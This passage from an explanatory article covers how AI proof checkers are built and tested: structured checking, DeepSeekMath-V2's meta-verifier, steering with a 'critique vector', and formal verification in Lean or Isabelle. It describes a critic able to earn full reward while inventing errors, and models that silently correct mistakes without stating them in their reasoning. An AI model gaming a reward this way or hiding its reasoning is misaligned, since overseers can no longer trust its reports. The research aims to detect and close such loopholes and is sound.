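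Another problem is that the proofs come from a public source. Sun discarded and repeated runs whose logs mentioned FirstProof. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when given a single prompt to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects that the model's training data included online discussion of the challenge. If so, the test may be contaminated for other models too; otherwise, Gemini with a one-line prompt outperformed the structured checker, which used a different model.

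A larger test supports the idea that structure helps detection. *Theoria* (2026) describes a checker that treats a proof as a series of changes and requires a justification for each one. Using GPT-5.5, it caught 90 of 95 planted errors across 15 subjects, while an ordinary judge using the same model caught 79. The checker caught 12 errors that the judge missed, and missed only one that the judge caught. But all 95 proofs were flawed, so this test can't show whether the checker also rejected more valid proofs.

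### Checking the critic's own objections

Sun's confirmation stage is a prompt, but developers can also train a model to check objections. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this meta-verification in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their critic reads a proof, lists any problems and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, they rewarded the critic only for matching an expert's score.

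That reward has a loophole. If the expert's score is 0 and the critic also gives 0, the critic earns the full reward even if it has invented the error it describes. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole in three stages:

1. Experts read a sample of the critic's reports and rated how accurate and well justified they were.
2. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the critic's report, then judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score.
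3. They continued training the critic with a new reward:

reward = correct format × (1 - |critic's score - expert's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

A report that invents an error now gets no reward if the meta-verifier rates it 0, even when its score is right. Kong and colleagues train a proof checker with a milder version, in which a report with the right verdict but a poor match to the known error still gets half the reward.

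After this training, the average rating of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, so they seem to contain fewer invented problems. The critic didn't become more accurate at scoring proofs. The ratings may also overstate the improvement, because they came from the meta-verifier and the critic was trained to get high ratings from it. Ratings from experts would be better evidence. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the critic invented a problem, or its detection and false alarm rates.

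Meta-verification may be more useful when several critics read the same proof. In an invented example, a critic has a 40% chance of finding a particular error on each reading and a 10% chance of inventing one in a valid proof. The table shows what happens if it reads each proof eight times, the readings are independent, and one objection is enough to reject the proof.

| Procedure | Detection | False alarms |
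|---|---|---|
| One reading | 40% | 10% |
| Eight readings | 98% | 57% |
| Eight readings, with a filter that removes 90% of invented errors and 10% of real ones | 97% | 8% |

Extra readings catch almost every error but also reject most valid proofs. The filter removes most of these false alarms with little downside. Real results would be worse, because a model that misreads a step once is likely to misread it again, and the meta-verifier may misread it in the same way.

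Shao and colleagues use a similar procedure to label new training proofs, with a vote among several meta-verifications on each objection. In the last two rounds of training, they used this procedure in place of all human labelling. They write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figures.

People can also do the filtering. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for research in economic theory, recommends treating each objection as a lead for a person to investigate. It reports that the critic objected to differences in convention and demanded unnecessary generality. A filter of either kind only examines objections that a critic has raised, so it can't catch an error that every reading missed, such as the paper's example of a flawed lemma that both the solver and the critic accept.

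### Strengthening a signal inside the model

A reasoning model might notice an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* looks for signs of this in four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers started each model's chain of thought with an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let it continue. In 55% to 77% of cases on grade-school problems, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning, then gave the correct final answer without mentioning any error. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected the mistake openly.

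The researchers call this hidden self-correction. In their main example, the model writes 3 + 4 = 7 in its final answer and works out the rest again. It may have noticed the mistake, or it may have redone the sum correctly without noticing. The models often recovered even when the researchers hid the original question, so they weren't just using it to solve the problem again. But the chain of thought still contained the numbers needed to redo the sum.

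Recovery was much rarer when the models made the mistakes themselves. The paper reports a rate of at most 1.9%, but that is a share of all problems, most of which the models reasoned through correctly. Among the grade-school problems where a model's own reasoning went wrong, it recovered in about 5% to 11%. The gap is still large, but part of it probably comes from difficulty, as with other planted errors.

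To strengthen the signal, the researchers compared each model's activations when it recovered from a planted mistake with its activations when its reasoning had been correct all along. The average difference is a direction in the model's internal state, which they call the critique vector. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer while the model works is a form of steering that needs no further training.

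Steering with the critique vector improved detection of natural errors in ProcessBench by about 5%. Overall accuracy, which also counts correct solutions, rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points depending on the model. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy for all four models, and adding a vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so the critique vector seems to influence error detection. The downside of steering is less clear. It could make Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions, though the paper describes this loss as insignificant.

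Stronger steering isn't always better. With a vector taken from harder problems, R1-32B's accuracy on the olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench rose 5.2 points at a strength of 0.4 but only 1.7 at full strength. A developer would have to tune the strength for each model. The results also don't show whether steering would help the much stronger critics now in use.

### Formal proof checking

All the remedies above leave the final judgment to a language model. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. Confident wording doesn't affect the result, and an unusual step passes if it follows the rules. The check fails if a premise is missing or a theorem is used outside its conditions.

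However, someone first has to translate the problem and the solution into the formal language, and the translation can be wrong. The persuasive error in the coat problem is to discount the original price instead of the raised one. A translator might write this as 80 × 1.25 - 80 × 0.25 = 80, which a proof assistant would accept because 100 - 20 = 80. But the equation doesn't describe the sale in the problem, where the coat costs 75 dollars. The error is now in the formal statement, and a person or a critic still has to compare that statement with the original wording.

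Even when the formal statement is correct, the formal proof may succeed although the written argument was flawed, because a translator may fill a gap or replace a bad step with a valid one. In the earlier proof about a/(1 + a²), for example, the inequality is true and follows easily from the fact that x/(1 + x²) is never more than 1/2, so a formal proof of the result wouldn't reveal the misuse of Jensen's inequality. To check the written argument, the translation has to follow it step by step.

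Failed translations can also cause false alarms. Sun notes that formal checking of advanced mathematics depends on libraries of definitions and theorems that people maintain by hand. If a library lacks a concept that a valid step needs, or the translator can't express the step, the check fails. This is now less of an obstacle for competition problems. Shao and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs. But a developer who treated every failed translation as an error would still reject some valid solutions, probably more often when they use unfamiliar methods.
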